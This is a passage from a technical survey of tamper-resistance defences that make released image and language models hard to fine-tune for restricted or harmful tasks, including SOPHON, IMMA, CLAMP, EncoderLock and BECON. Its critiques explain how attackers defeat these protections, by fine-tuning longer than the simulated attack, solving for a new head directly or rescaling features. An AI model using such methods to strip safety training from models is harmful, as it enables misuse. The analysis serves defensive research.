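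The length of the attack is the more likely explanation, since SOPHON's simulation runs for 50 steps and the longer attack took about 12,500. An unfamiliar optimizer can't explain the result, because SOPHON simulates Adam, the optimizer used in the attack. The ratio of attack steps to simulated steps doesn't decide the outcome alone, as MLAC simulated 16 steps and held up against 1,000. But SOPHON's result shows that protection can last through the first few thousand steps and then wear off.

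Slow attacks also revealed that the protected model retained some of the information the attacker wants. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.9% after 20 epochs, while a model that ignored the image would get about 10%. To score so far below chance, the protected model must still be able to tell the classes apart.

SOPHON raised the diffusion model's loss on faces, the restricted domain, to 0.990 before any attack. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, that loss was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch, and the protected model could barely remove noise from pictures of faces. The loss on the original task rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. However, the loss on faces fell from 0.750 to 0.705 in the last five epochs of the attack, so the experiment doesn't show what loss a longer attack would have reached.

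Researchers have since adapted the nested loops to language models. *TamperBench* (2026) describes TAR's outer loop as training for a low safety loss on the attacked copy.

### IMMA

IMMA, Zheng and Yeh's method for text-to-image models, simulates the attack in an inner loop that takes a single gradient step of a standard adaptation method such as LoRA. The outer loop then changes only the cross-attention layers, where the network combines the text prompt with the image.

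A one-step attacker would be very weak if it started afresh each time, so IMMA keeps the attacker's weights from one outer step to the next. The simulated attack therefore gets further as the defence goes on. When an adaptation method fine-tunes the same layers that the defence changes, IMMA copies the attacker's new values into the model before making them worse. When Zheng and Yeh removed either feature, the attacker learned the target concept. When they removed the inner loop and simply maximised the loss, they ruined the model, and it produced poor images even after it was adapted to an unrelated concept.

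The clearest results for IMMA concern objects, such as parachutes or churches, that an earlier method had erased from Stable Diffusion. After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5% of the generated pictures without IMMA and in 2.2% with it.

Immunization badly degraded the permitted uses. Recognition of the nine other objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% when the model was immunized against garbage trucks. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this as a limitation. A developer of a general image generator could hardly accept such a loss to block one object.

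For artistic styles, the measured protection depends heavily on the image similarity measure used. Across eight artists, the SGR was between 15 and 40 with DINO and between 1 and 9 with CLIP. All 30 people in a user study found the images from the unprotected model closer to the artist's style, which suggests that the difference was easy to see.

IMMA assumes that the attacker wants one known concept and uses an adaptation method similar to the simulated one. Zheng and Yeh tested the second assumption by immunizing against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model's own weights, and attacking with Textual Inversion, which only learns a new word for the prompt. The immunization still gave protection, also when the two methods were swapped, but they show this only with sample images. In a test with ten personal objects, protection was weakest against DreamBooth itself, and for two of the objects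 the attacker did better with the immunized model than with the unprotected one. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024), a follow-up, extends the method to several concepts at once.

Each outer step takes little computation because it simulates only one step and changes a small part of the network. But the developer has to choose the concepts before release and needs example images for each one.

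### CLAMP

SOPHON's results with Adam suggest that an attacker can often overcome a defence built on a short simulation by fine-tuning for longer than the simulation did. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found the same pattern in six defences for language models, where continuing the same attack raised harmfulness in all 72 runs tested.

In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) try to limit what the attacker can gain by training for longer than the simulation covers. Their method, CLAMP, grew out of a workshop paper, *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, which proposed trapping the attacker in a poor minimum of the harmful loss. CLAMP aims to make harmful training contractive, meaning that each update is at most $c$ times the size of the one before, for a fixed $c < 1$.

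If this holds, the attacker can only travel a limited distance. Let $u_K$ be the last simulated update. All later updates together, however many there are, can move the weights by at most

$$\|u_K\|\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots) = \frac{\|u_K\|}{1-c}$$

This distance is ten times the length of the last simulated update when $c = 0.9$ and a hundred times when $c = 0.99$. A summary of the CLAMP paper on the site Paper Notes describes the rest of the method. CLAMP uses the distance, the slope of the harmful loss and a limit on how fast that slope changes to calculate the most that the attacker's loss could still fall. The outer loop minimises the sum of this maximum and the fall already observed in the simulation.

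Three further terms support the bound. The first pushes $c$ below 1. It estimates $c$ by changing the copy's weights slightly and measuring how much that change has shrunk after one update. The second raises the curvature of the harmful loss along the attacker's path, and the third keeps the harmful loss high at the starting point.

That last term is essential because contraction alone does not protect the model. Gradient descent on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss is also contractive, and it converges to the minimum. The attacker's fine-tuning has to get stuck where the loss is still high, so CLAMP controls both the starting loss and the possible improvement.

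The main assumption is that the attacker's learning rate and optimizer make the updates contract, so that small differences in the weights shrink. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $a$, an update multiplies small differences in a direction with curvature $h$ by $1 - ah$. Suppose $h = 5$. At $a = 0.1$ the factor is 0.5, so differences halve with each step. At $a = 0.5$ it is $-1.5$, so they grow, and the bound no longer applies. Any guarantee also holds only while the weights stay in the region where the estimates are valid.

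In the results the Paper Notes summary reports, CLAMP holds up better over time than the condition-number method. On the Stanford Cars task, the condition-number method's SGR fell from 7.9 after 10 epochs to 1.6 after 50, while CLAMP's fell from 29.4 to 24.5. On Stable Diffusion, CLAMP's SGR rose slightly, from 25.2 to 28.6, between epochs 5 and 35. On language models, CLAMP was only one or two points ahead of Booster.

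CLAMP's advantage over IMMA is less certain. Sarker and colleagues reported an SGR of 26.7 for CLAMP and 4.6 for IMMA. When Li and colleagues tested each method under its original settings, IMMA scored between 17.6 and 23.6 across five artists and CLAMP between 18.4 and 40.1. The two were about equal for Van Gogh and Kilian Eng, and CLAMP was far ahead for Tyler Edlin. CLAMP's effect on image classifiers also varied, lowering a probe's accuracy from 42.7% to 33.5% on flowers but only from 29.5% to 28.0% on dishes. Li and colleagues also weakened both methods considerably by changing the attacker's data or settings.

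CLAMP seems to harm permitted uses the least of the nested-loop methods. According to the same summary, harmless fine-tuning of the classifiers worked slightly better after immunization than before. On Stable Diffusion, similarity on harmless concepts fell by 7.7%, compared with 13.9% for IMMA. Building the defence still requires harmful data and a simulated attack at every outer step, plus extra passes through the network to estimate contraction and curvature. It avoids computing full second-derivative matrices, which makes it feasible for models with 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

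### Private Mask Pre-Training

All the methods so far need data for the task they block. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, argue that a developer usually can't know what people will do with a released model. Their alternative, Private Mask Pre-Training, is meant to make the model hard to fine-tune for any task unless the user has a secret key. It has no inner loop and no restricted domain.

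The key is a mask, a list of the weights that were pre-trained. The developer runs a short warm-up of 500 iterations and looks for the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Once this set stops changing, the developer fixes it and pre-trains only those weights. The other 30% keep their values but are still used in every calculation. The developer publishes all the weights together and keeps the mask private.

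An attacker without the mask will update both groups. Wang and colleagues argue that this disrupts the model, because the loss is fairly flat in the directions pre-training explored and steep in the others. They support this with a proposition that a small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ raises the expected pre-training loss by at least some constant times $\eta^2$.

The argument has a gap. Expanding the loss $L$ around the released weights for an update with gradient $g$ gives

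$$L(\theta - \eta g) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla L,\, g\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

The proposition relies on the last term, but for small steps the middle term is larger. Pre-training never adjusted the frozen weights, so their gradient is usually not zero, and changing them may well lower the loss. Wang and colleagues note that the middle term has no guaranteed sign, so the inequality doesn't follow in general. The pre-training loss is also not what most attackers care about. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

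Wang and colleagues pre-trained a language model of about 1.1 billion parameters with and without the mask and fine-tuned both versions on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, and the last two columns are for full fine-tuning without the mask.

| Task | Ordinary, as released | Masked, as released | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Masked, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
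| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.7 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 50.6 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.8 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 36.8 | 38.7 | 86.5 | 78.2 |

Fine-tuning without the mask works less well, but it still works. On SST-2 the attacker gained 25 points instead of 32, which would probably satisfy an attacker who wanted a sentiment classifier.

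The scores in the two middle-left columns don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the mask does not harm the released model. SST-2 and QNLI have two possible answers and MNLI has three, so guessing would score about 50% on the first two and 33% on MNLI. A model that had learned nothing would therefore look equally well preserved. Pre-training was also very short, at about 164 million tokens (20,000 updates of 32 sequences with 256 tokens each). It is still an open question whether a fully trained model could do without updating 30% of its weights.

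The experiment needed only one GPU, which is misleading for the same reason. Private Mask Pre-Training has to be part of pre-training from the beginning, so a developer with a finished model would have to train it again. For a large language model, that takes far more compute than any of the nested-loop defences.

The defence assumes that the attacker can't find the mask. Wang and colleagues compared the gradients of trained and frozen weights and found that the two distributions overlap too much to classify individual weights reliably. They assume an attacker who doesn't know what share of weights the mask covers or what gradients to expect, and who makes only a few observations. A determined attacker might know more, especially after reading the paper. Frozen weights also keep their random initial values, so the developer would have to keep the initialisation secret as well as the mask.

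Legitimate users are in the same position as attackers unless they have the mask. With it, they can restrict their updates to the trained weights, which in the experiments worked as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. The developer must therefore decide whom to trust with the mask, and a single leak would give everyone else the same access.

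## Building representation-level protection into an image encoder

An attacker who trains a linear probe can use only the features that the frozen backbone provides. If the features of restricted images contained no information about the harmful classes, no new head would help, whatever optimizer or learning rate the attacker chose. Representation-level defences for image classifiers are designed to approach this condition, but they use different measures of it. NTL measures the distance between the permitted and restricted features, EncoderLock measures how well newly trained heads perform, and the condition-number method measures how fast a probe can learn.

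### Moving the restricted features away

NTL trains the network on the permitted task while increasing the product of two quantities, the loss on restricted data and the distance $d$ between the two sets of features. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

$$L_{\text{NTL}} = L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha\, L_R\, d), \qquad d = \min(\beta',\; \alpha'\,\text{MMD})$$

Both losses are KL divergences between the model's predictions and the true labels. The scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are 0.1, and the caps $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are 1. The caps keep the restricted term from outweighing the permitted task. An owner with no restricted data can use a variant that generates artificial images around the permitted ones and treats those as the restricted domain.

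MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares two sets of points through the similarities between pairs. If $p$ and $p'$ are random permitted features and $r$ and $r'$ random restricted ones, then

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|p-p'\|^2}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|r-r'\|^2}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\|p-r\|^2}\big]$$

This is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. It contains no class labels, so it offers little protection against a new head.

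Suppose the features have two coordinates, and each domain has two equally common classes, one at $(0, 1)$ and the other at $(0, -1)$. The MMD between the domains is 0. A defence moves the restricted classes to $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which raises the MMD to about 1.02. The released head can now fail on restricted images, for instance if it gives the first coordinate a large weight towards one class. But the restricted classes are still 2 apart, so a new head that uses only the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

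The first two terms of the MMD also grow when the features within a domain bunch together. This brings the classes closer together, but a linear head can compensate with larger weights unless the features coincide exactly. The other factor in the product, $L_R$, uses class labels, but it depends on the predictions of the released head, and the attacker discards that head.

The same gap appears in trained networks. In *Probe-Me-Not*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024) plotted an NTL-protected backbone's features for restricted images and found that images of the same class still clustered together. A new head reached 77.3% accuracy on the restricted digits, compared with 94.7% before protection.

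An objective that includes the classes avoids this problem. One example in the survey by Hong and colleagues is NTP, which lowers a Fisher discriminant score on the restricted data. This score is high when the class means are far apart and each class is tightly clustered. In the two-coordinate example, moving the restricted domain would not change the score, so the move would not help meet NTP's objective.

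### EncoderLock

Ding and colleagues designed EncoderLock, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, specifically to defend against new heads. They assume that the attacker keeps the backbone frozen but can train any kind of head on it, usually with about a tenth of the restricted training data. The attacker may not have the weights, since some companies sell access to a backbone through an interface that returns only features.

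EncoderLock changes as few weights as possible, to limit the damage to permitted tasks. It gives each backbone weight $\theta_i$ a score:

$$\left|\frac{\partial L_R / \partial \theta_i}{\partial L_S / \partial \theta_i}\right|$$

A high score means that changing the weight would affect the restricted task much more than the permitted one. By default, EncoderLock selects the 100 highest-scoring weights in each of up to 100 rounds, so it changes at most 10,000 weights, less than 0.1% of those in a ResNet-18.

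It then trains the selected weights on

$$L_S + \log\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{L_S}{L_R}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 1000$. The penalty falls when the restricted loss rises or the permitted loss falls. Its slope with respect to $L_R$ is never steeper than $1/L_R$, so the pressure to raise the restricted loss weakens as that loss grows. This makes the runaway growth that Deng and colleagues saw with ordinary cross-entropy less likely.

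The full procedure, which Ding and colleagues call self-challenging training, repeats these steps:

1. Score the weights and add the best 100 to the list.
2. Train only the weights on the list, using the current restricted head to compute $L_R$.
3. Discard that head and train a new one from random weights on restricted data, with the backbone frozen.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy on held-out restricted images. Stop if it is below a chosen target, and otherwise start another round.

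Step 3 is needed because a backbone trained against one fixed head could make that head fail while still producing features that work well with other heads. Like SOPHON, EncoderLock simulates an attack, but its simulated attacker trains only the head. This puts it on the border between parameter-level and representation-level defence. Its objective is a loss, but the loss of a freshly trained head mostly reflects how much useful information that head can extract from the features.

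Steps 3 and 4 require labelled restricted data. If the developer has only unlabelled images, EncoderLock replaces both losses with a contrastive loss, which is low when two altered copies of the same image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. Training keeps this loss low on permitted images and raises it on restricted ones, which makes the restricted images harder to tell apart by their features. This variant needs no heads because the loss acts on the features directly.

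However, the contrastive loss measures how well the features separate individual images, while an attacker only needs them to separate classes. In a batch of 100 images from ten equally common classes, the loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ if all images of a class have identical features and different classes have a similarity of zero. It is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ if all 100 images have identical features. The loss can therefore rise from 0 to half of its value at full collapse while the classes remain perfectly separable. Ding and colleagues did find small class clusters left in the restricted features.

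If a developer has no images of the restricted domain and can only describe it, for example as "military vehicles", GPT-4 writes prompts for an image generator, and the unlabelled variant trains on the resulting 1,000 images. Ding and colleagues measure how similar the images from different prompts are and have GPT-4 rewrite prompts whose images are too similar. "Antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" produced similar features because both objects have a barrel.

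### What EncoderLock achieved

The main tests used five sets of digit images: MNIST and USPS (handwritten), SVHN (house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) and Synthetic Digits. Each row of the table covers one permitted set, and the restricted accuracy is the average over the other four. All figures are percentages for the labelled variant, before and after protection.

| Permitted set | VGG-11, permitted | VGG-11, restricted | ResNet-18, permitted | ResNet-18, restricted |
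|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5 → 99.3 | 69.5 → 14.8 | 99.5 → 99.1 | 69.4 → 17.6 |
| USPS | 97.9 → 94.9 | 77.1 → 15.1 | 96.1 → 95.7 | 61.6 → 12.7 |
| SVHN | 94.0 → 90.5 | 89.1 → 20.9 | 91.1 → 90.1 | 86.1 → 11.7 |
| MNIST-M | 94.2 → 92.7 | 83.3 → 20.7 | 91.5 → 90.4 | 79.3 → 15.6 |
| Synthetic Digits | 99.8 → 98.9 | 88.2 → 30.3 | 99.4 → 97.8 | 85.9 → 14.9 |

Accuracy on the restricted sets fell close to the 10% of random guessing in most cases, while accuracy on the permitted sets fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points on VGG-11 and 0.4 to 1.7 points on ResNet-18. Protection was weakest on VGG-11 with Synthetic Digits as the permitted set, where new heads still reached about 41% on both SVHN and MNIST-M. Ding and colleagues attribute the SVHN result to that dataset's similarity to Synthetic Digits. A defence can hardly remove the features a restricted task needs when the permitted task relies on much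 the same ones.

Changing the shape of the head didn't help the attacker. With MNIST permitted and USPS restricted, Ding and colleagues trained sixteen heads with one to four layers and up to 4,096 hidden units per layer. Twelve scored exactly 17.89%, the share of zeros in the USPS test set, and the other four scores also match the shares of single digits. Each head therefore appears to have predicted a single digit for every image. This could happen because the features contain no class information, or because training failed for a simpler reason, such as the scale of the features. Standardising the features before training the heads would test whether scale is the cause.

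The unlabelled variant preserved the permitted task better (no VGG-11 backbone lost more than 1.5 points) but was much less reliable at lowering accuracy on other tasks. With SVHN permitted, accuracy on Synthetic Digits fell only from 97.0% to 94.0%.

In a more realistic test, the permitted task was ImageNette and the restricted one was a set of photographs of military vehicles:

| ResNet-18 backbone | Permitted accuracy | Restricted accuracy |
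|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 96.6 | 60.6 |
| Labelled restricted images | 94.2 | 11.5 |
| Unlabelled restricted images | 93.4 | 18.3 |
| Description only, refined prompts | 92.9 | 23.7 |

A description alone therefore gave three-quarters of the protection that labelled images did. Prompt quality mattered a lot, since GPT-4's first prompts left restricted accuracy at 38.6%.

The defence can also damage tasks that the developer did not mean to block. In the military test, performance fell more on recognising types of firearm than on recognising ordinary vehicles, probably because the defence had suppressed features of gun barrels. In a more extreme case, a VGG-11 with SVHN permitted and USPS restricted fell from 95.3% to 12.0% accuracy on MNIST. A developer should therefore test the protected model on a range of harmless tasks, especially those close to the restricted domain.

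Results on a larger backbone were mixed. Ding and colleagues protected a vision transformer released by Facebook, with ImageNette as the permitted task. Accuracy on STL-10 fell from 73.5% to 10.5%, but new heads still reached 36.7% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on MNIST. Blocking CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy on the permitted task by 4.6 percentage points.

EncoderLock takes little compute to build, at 0.1 to 6 GPU-hours in these experiments. But its threat model excludes attackers who have the weights and also train the backbone. The defence changes at most 10,000 weights, and nothing in its objective makes those changes hard to reverse.

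### Making a harmful probe learn slowly

The condition-number method leaves the class information in the features and tries to make it slow to extract. Zheng and colleagues analyse a linear probe with squared loss. As before, each row of $F$ holds the features of one restricted image. Let $y$ be the attacker's targets and $w$ the weights of a head with one output. The loss, its gradient and its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) are

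$$L(w) = \|Fw - y\|^2, \qquad \nabla L = 2F^\top(Fw - y), \qquad H = 2F^\top F$$

The gradient is zero at the best head $w^*$, and because the loss is quadratic, the gradient anywhere else is $H(w - w^*)$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $a$ therefore changes the error to

$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (I - aH)(w_t - w^*)$$

As in the CLAMP example, each step multiplies the error along a direction with curvature $h$ by $1 - ah$. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because training diverges if $a$ is above $2/h_{\max}$. With $a = 1/h_{\max}$, the error in the steepest direction disappears in one step, and the error in the flattest direction after $t$ steps is

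$$\left(1 - \frac{h_{\min}}{h_{\max}}\right)^t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t$$

times its starting value, where $\kappa$ is the condition number.

| Condition number | Slowest error after 100 steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | about 46,000 |

The defender wants $\kappa$ to be high for the harmful task and low for permitted ones. Zheng and colleagues first consider a linear backbone, a square matrix $\theta$ that multiplies the input. If $X$ holds the raw inputs, then $F = X\theta$ and the curvature matrix is $\theta^\top X^\top X \theta$, leaving out the factor of 2. They call a backbone immunized if it meets three conditions:

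- $\kappa$ for the harmful task is much higher than it would be on the raw inputs.
- $\kappa$ for the permitted task is no higher than on the raw inputs.
- The best achievable loss on the permitted task is about the same as before.

Any invertible $\theta$ meets the last condition exactly, because a new head can undo the transformation. A new head can also undo it for the harmful task, so an attacker who trains for long enough loses no performance.

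### The two regularizers

To change the condition numbers, Zheng and colleagues add two terms to the permitted task's loss. For a curvature matrix with singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_k > 0$, where $k$ is the rank and $p$ the size of the matrix, they are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(s_1^2 - \frac{1}{p}\sum_i s_i^2\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i s_i^2 - s_k^2}$$

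Training minimises $R_{\text{well}}$ on the permitted data and $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the harmful data. $R_{\text{well}}$ comes from earlier work and compares the largest squared singular value with the average. A small gradient step on it multiplies every singular value except the largest by the same factor and makes the largest relatively smaller, so $\kappa$ falls. $R_{\text{ill}}$ is new and compares the average squared singular value with the smallest. A small gradient step on it makes the smallest singular value relatively smaller, so $\kappa$ rises.

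These guarantees concern steps on the curvature matrix, but training changes $\theta$. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply each regularizer's gradient by the inverse of $X^\top X$ for the relevant data, which makes the guarantees hold for steps on $\theta$ too. The guarantees hold only for each regularizer separately. When both are combined with the permitted task's loss, the developer has to balance the loss terms by adjusting their weights.

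Success also depends on the data. If the permitted and harmful inputs vary along the same directions, and those directions rank in the same order by amount of variation, no backbone can minimise one condition number while maximising the other. EncoderLock had the same difficulty with similar domains.

### Results on linear and deep models

Zheng and colleagues report the factor by which each condition number changes, and divide the harmful factor by the permitted one to get a relative immunization ratio. On a dataset of house prices, with lot area as the permitted target and sale price as the "harmful" one, the harmful condition number rose 19-fold and the permitted one fell to 5% of its original value, giving a ratio of 356. IMMA's nested loops raised both condition numbers, giving a ratio of only 2.

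The ratio can be high even when the harmful task's condition number changes little. Optimising the two condition numbers directly, without the regularizers, gave a ratio of 93 on the house prices, mostly by making the permitted task faster to learn. The harmful condition number rose only 1.5-fold.

On MNIST, Zheng and colleagues treated the recognition of each digit as a separate task and tried all 90 pairs of a permitted and a harmful digit. The regularizers worked on every pair, but direct optimisation failed on 32 of them.

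For deep networks, they started with models pre-trained on ImageNet and immunized only the last layers, using the condition number of a probe on the network's features. The method has no guarantee here because the backbone is no longer linear.

| Model | Harmful task | Harmful $\kappa$ | Permitted $\kappa$ | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Stanford Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2 → 62.4 |
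| ResNet-18 | Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2 → 65.0 |
| ViT | Stanford Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8 → 82.8 |
| ViT | Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8 → 83.2 |

Country211 is a set of photographs labelled by country. Probes on Stanford Cars learned more slowly on the immunized models than on those protected by the other methods compared. But the changes are much smaller than those in the linear theory's examples. If $\kappa$ rises 2.4-fold, the slowest direction takes about 2.4 times as many steps, which is a minor inconvenience for an attacker training a small matrix on stored features.

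The measurements are also rough because, to save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed each condition number from groups of 100 images. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a group's curvature matrix has at most 100 non-zero singular values and gives no information about the remaining directions.

A more basic objection to slowing down a linear probe is that, with squared loss, the attacker can solve for the best head directly instead of using gradient descent. An attacker who prefers gradient descent can first replace $F$ with $F(F^\top F)^{-1/2}$, which has a condition number of 1. With 512 features, either calculation takes a fraction of a second and fails only if rounding errors obscure the weakest directions. Deep networks have a related weakness. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an informed attacker can undo many such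 defences in exchange for a linear increase in model size.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

Even plain gradient descent can be fast when the condition number is large. Consider a harmful loss with curvature 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another, and suppose the released model has an error of 1 in each. The condition number is 10,000 and the starting loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000 \cdot 1^2 + 1 \cdot 1^2) = 5000.5$$

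One step with $a = 1/10{,}000$ removes the error in the steep direction and reduces the loss to about 0.5. The flat direction will take tens of thousands of steps, as the theory predicts, but the attacker has already removed 99.99% of the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues correct the theory by adding gradients to the analysis. Let $G_t$ be the gap between the harmful loss at step $t$ and its minimum, $g_i$ the gradient at step $i$, and $r = 1 - 1/\kappa$. They assume a loss whose curvature always lies between two positive values $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$, and an attacker who uses gradient descent on the full dataset. Their upper bound on the gap is

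$$G_{t+1} \le r^{t+1} G_0 + \frac{(a h_{\max} - 1)^2}{2 h_{\max}} \sum_{i=0}^{t} r^{t-i}\|g_i\|^2$$

With $a = 1/h_{\max}$ the second term vanishes, which leaves a bound of the kind that Zheng and colleagues relied on. To guarantee slow training, a defender needs a lower bound. For $\kappa > 2$ and learning rates from $1/(\kappa h_{\max})$ up to $2/h_{\max}$, it is

$$G_{t+1} \ge r^{3(t+1)} G_0 - \left(a - \frac{1}{\kappa h_{\max}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right) \sum_{i=0}^{t} r^{3(t-i)}\|g_i\|^2$$

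The paper starts both sums at $i = 1$, but its proof gives $i = 0$. A similar bound covers smaller learning rates. A large condition number $\kappa$ keeps the first term high, but large gradients can make the second term cancel it. In the example above, the starting gradient is about 10,000 and the lower bound after one step is about $-5000$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The defender needs both a large $\kappa$ and small harmful gradients, so the released weights should lie on a plateau of the harmful loss.

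A plateau without a large condition number would be no use either. Under the same assumptions,

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2h_{\max}} \le G \le \frac{\|g\|^2}{2h_{\min}}$$

If the gradient has size 0.1 and $h_{\min} = 1$, the gap is at most 0.005, so the model has nearly finished learning the harmful task. With $h_{\min} = 0.01$, the gap can be as large as 0.5. Low curvature in some directions allows the loss to be both flat and high.

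But the lower bound includes the gradients along the attacker's whole path, and a defence can flatten the loss only in a limited region around the released weights. Rosati and colleagues add that only flattening the loss lets the attacker use a larger learning rate.

### BECON

Nguyen and colleagues turned this analysis into a defence for language models, BECON. It adds two kinds of term to ordinary safety training.

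The plateau term takes a step of fixed length $\rho$ down the gradient $g$ of the harmful loss and penalises the resulting fall in that loss. For small $\rho$, this fall is approximately $\rho\|g\|$, so the penalty makes the gradient smaller. Examples whose loss changes most in the step get the most weight.

The other terms are meant to raise the condition number with respect to the model's trainable weights. The exact value is infeasible to compute for a large model, so BECON splits each harmful batch into small groups and computes a gradient for each. The largest squared gradient gives a lower bound on the highest curvature of an approximate Hessian, and the smallest gives an upper bound on the lowest non-zero curvature. BECON raises the first bound and lowers the second.

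To test the terms separately, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three harmless tasks with 20% harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a moderation model judged harmful.

| Harmless task | Ordinary safety training | Condition-number terms only | Plateau term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 36.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
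| AG News (news topics) | 34.6 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 23.9 | 20.1 | 8.9 | 3.7 |

Only the GSM8K row clearly supports combining the condition-number terms with the plateau term. On the other two tasks, the condition-number terms alone did almost as well. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate curvature from flatness, because BECON's stand-ins for curvature are themselves gradient sizes. An adapted version of Zheng and colleagues' method gave harmful scores of 28% to 39%, slightly worse than ordinary safety training.

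Against an attacker who had the weights and used only harmful data, BECON delayed the damage. With LoRA, the harmful score rose from 1.0% after 5 epochs to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Booster, which has a very similar plateau term but no condition-number term, did slightly better at five of the six training lengths. BECON did better at five of six learning rates, but its harmful score still reached 54.5% at the highest rate. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. BECON also lowered accuracy on two general benchmarks by about 4 points.

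They didn't test the plateau idea on image classifiers, where replacing the head creates a further problem. A plateau around the released weights includes the released head, and the attacker starts from a different one. For a linear probe with squared loss and a new head that starts at zero, the first gradient is

$$\nabla L(0) = -2F^\top y$$

To make this small for a given feature scale, the defender has to make the features nearly uncorrelated with the harmful labels. For a plateau to persist under a new head, then, the defence must weaken the class information in the features. Neither NTL's distance term nor a large condition number does this.

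## Testing protection against a replaced and retrained classifier head

An attacker whose classes differ from the developer's will discard the released classifier head and train a new one. Accuracy may still be low after that for several reasons, some of which the attacker can remove by training the head better.

### Spoiled heads, rescaled features and collapsed features

Suppose a backbone gives each restricted image two features, $u$ and $v$, each either 1 or −1. The harmful label $y$ is also 1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. The feature $v$ always equals $y$, while $u$ equals $y$ for 80% of the images with each label. A head with weights $(w_u, w_v)$ predicts the sign of the score $w_u u + w_v v$, so the head $(0, 1)$ is always right.

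In the spoiled-head case, the defender leaves the features alone and changes the head so that it predicts 1 for every image, which lowers accuracy to 50%. The attacker starts a new head at $(0, 0)$ and trains it by gradient descent on the average squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step gives $(0.6, 1)$, which classifies every image correctly.

**Rescaled features.** The defender multiplies the second feature by 0.01, so the backbone now returns $(u, 0.01v)$. The head $(0, 100)$ gives the same scores as the original head, so a perfect head still exists, but gradient descent takes a long time to find it. After one step the head is $(0.6, 0.01)$ and its score is $0.6u + 0.0001v$, so its predictions follow $u$ and are 80% accurate.

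To see how long the rest takes, let $q = 0.01\,w_v$ be the weight that $v$ effectively has in the score. At this learning rate $w_u$ stays close to $0.6(1-q)$, and

$$q_{t+1} \approx q_t + 0.000064\,(1 - q_t)$$

The head classifies every image correctly once $q$ exceeds $w_u$, which happens at $q = 0.375$, after about 7,300 steps. The condition number has risen from 4 to about 15,600.

An attacker can fit the head faster than that. The least-squares formula $(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top y$, where each row of $F$ holds one image's features, gives $(0, 100)$ immediately. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation restores the original problem, which can be solved in one step. Even switching to Adam helps a lot, because it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however small the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need roughly 400 steps.

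The defender collapses the features by making the backbone return $(0, 0)$ for every restricted image. Every head, linear or not, then gives the same answer for all of them and scores 50%, so the attacker has to retrain the backbone. With a partial collapse to $(u, 0)$, the attacker would still score 80%.

The second case holds for much more than a change of scale. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and suppose the defence turns the features $f(x)$ into $A f(x)$. For any head $W$ that worked on the old features, the attacker can use $W' = WA^{-1}$, because

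$$W' A f(x) = W A^{-1} A f(x) = W f(x)$$

The scores are the same for every image, so the accuracy is too. Any linear head on the changed features also has an equivalent on the original features, so the lowest loss that a linear head can reach is the same before and after the change. The same holds for deeper heads, since their first layer can absorb $A^{-1}$. If $A$ is not invertible, there is a direction $n \neq 0$ with $An = 0$. Two images whose original features differed only along $n$ then have identical features after the change, and no head can tell them apart.

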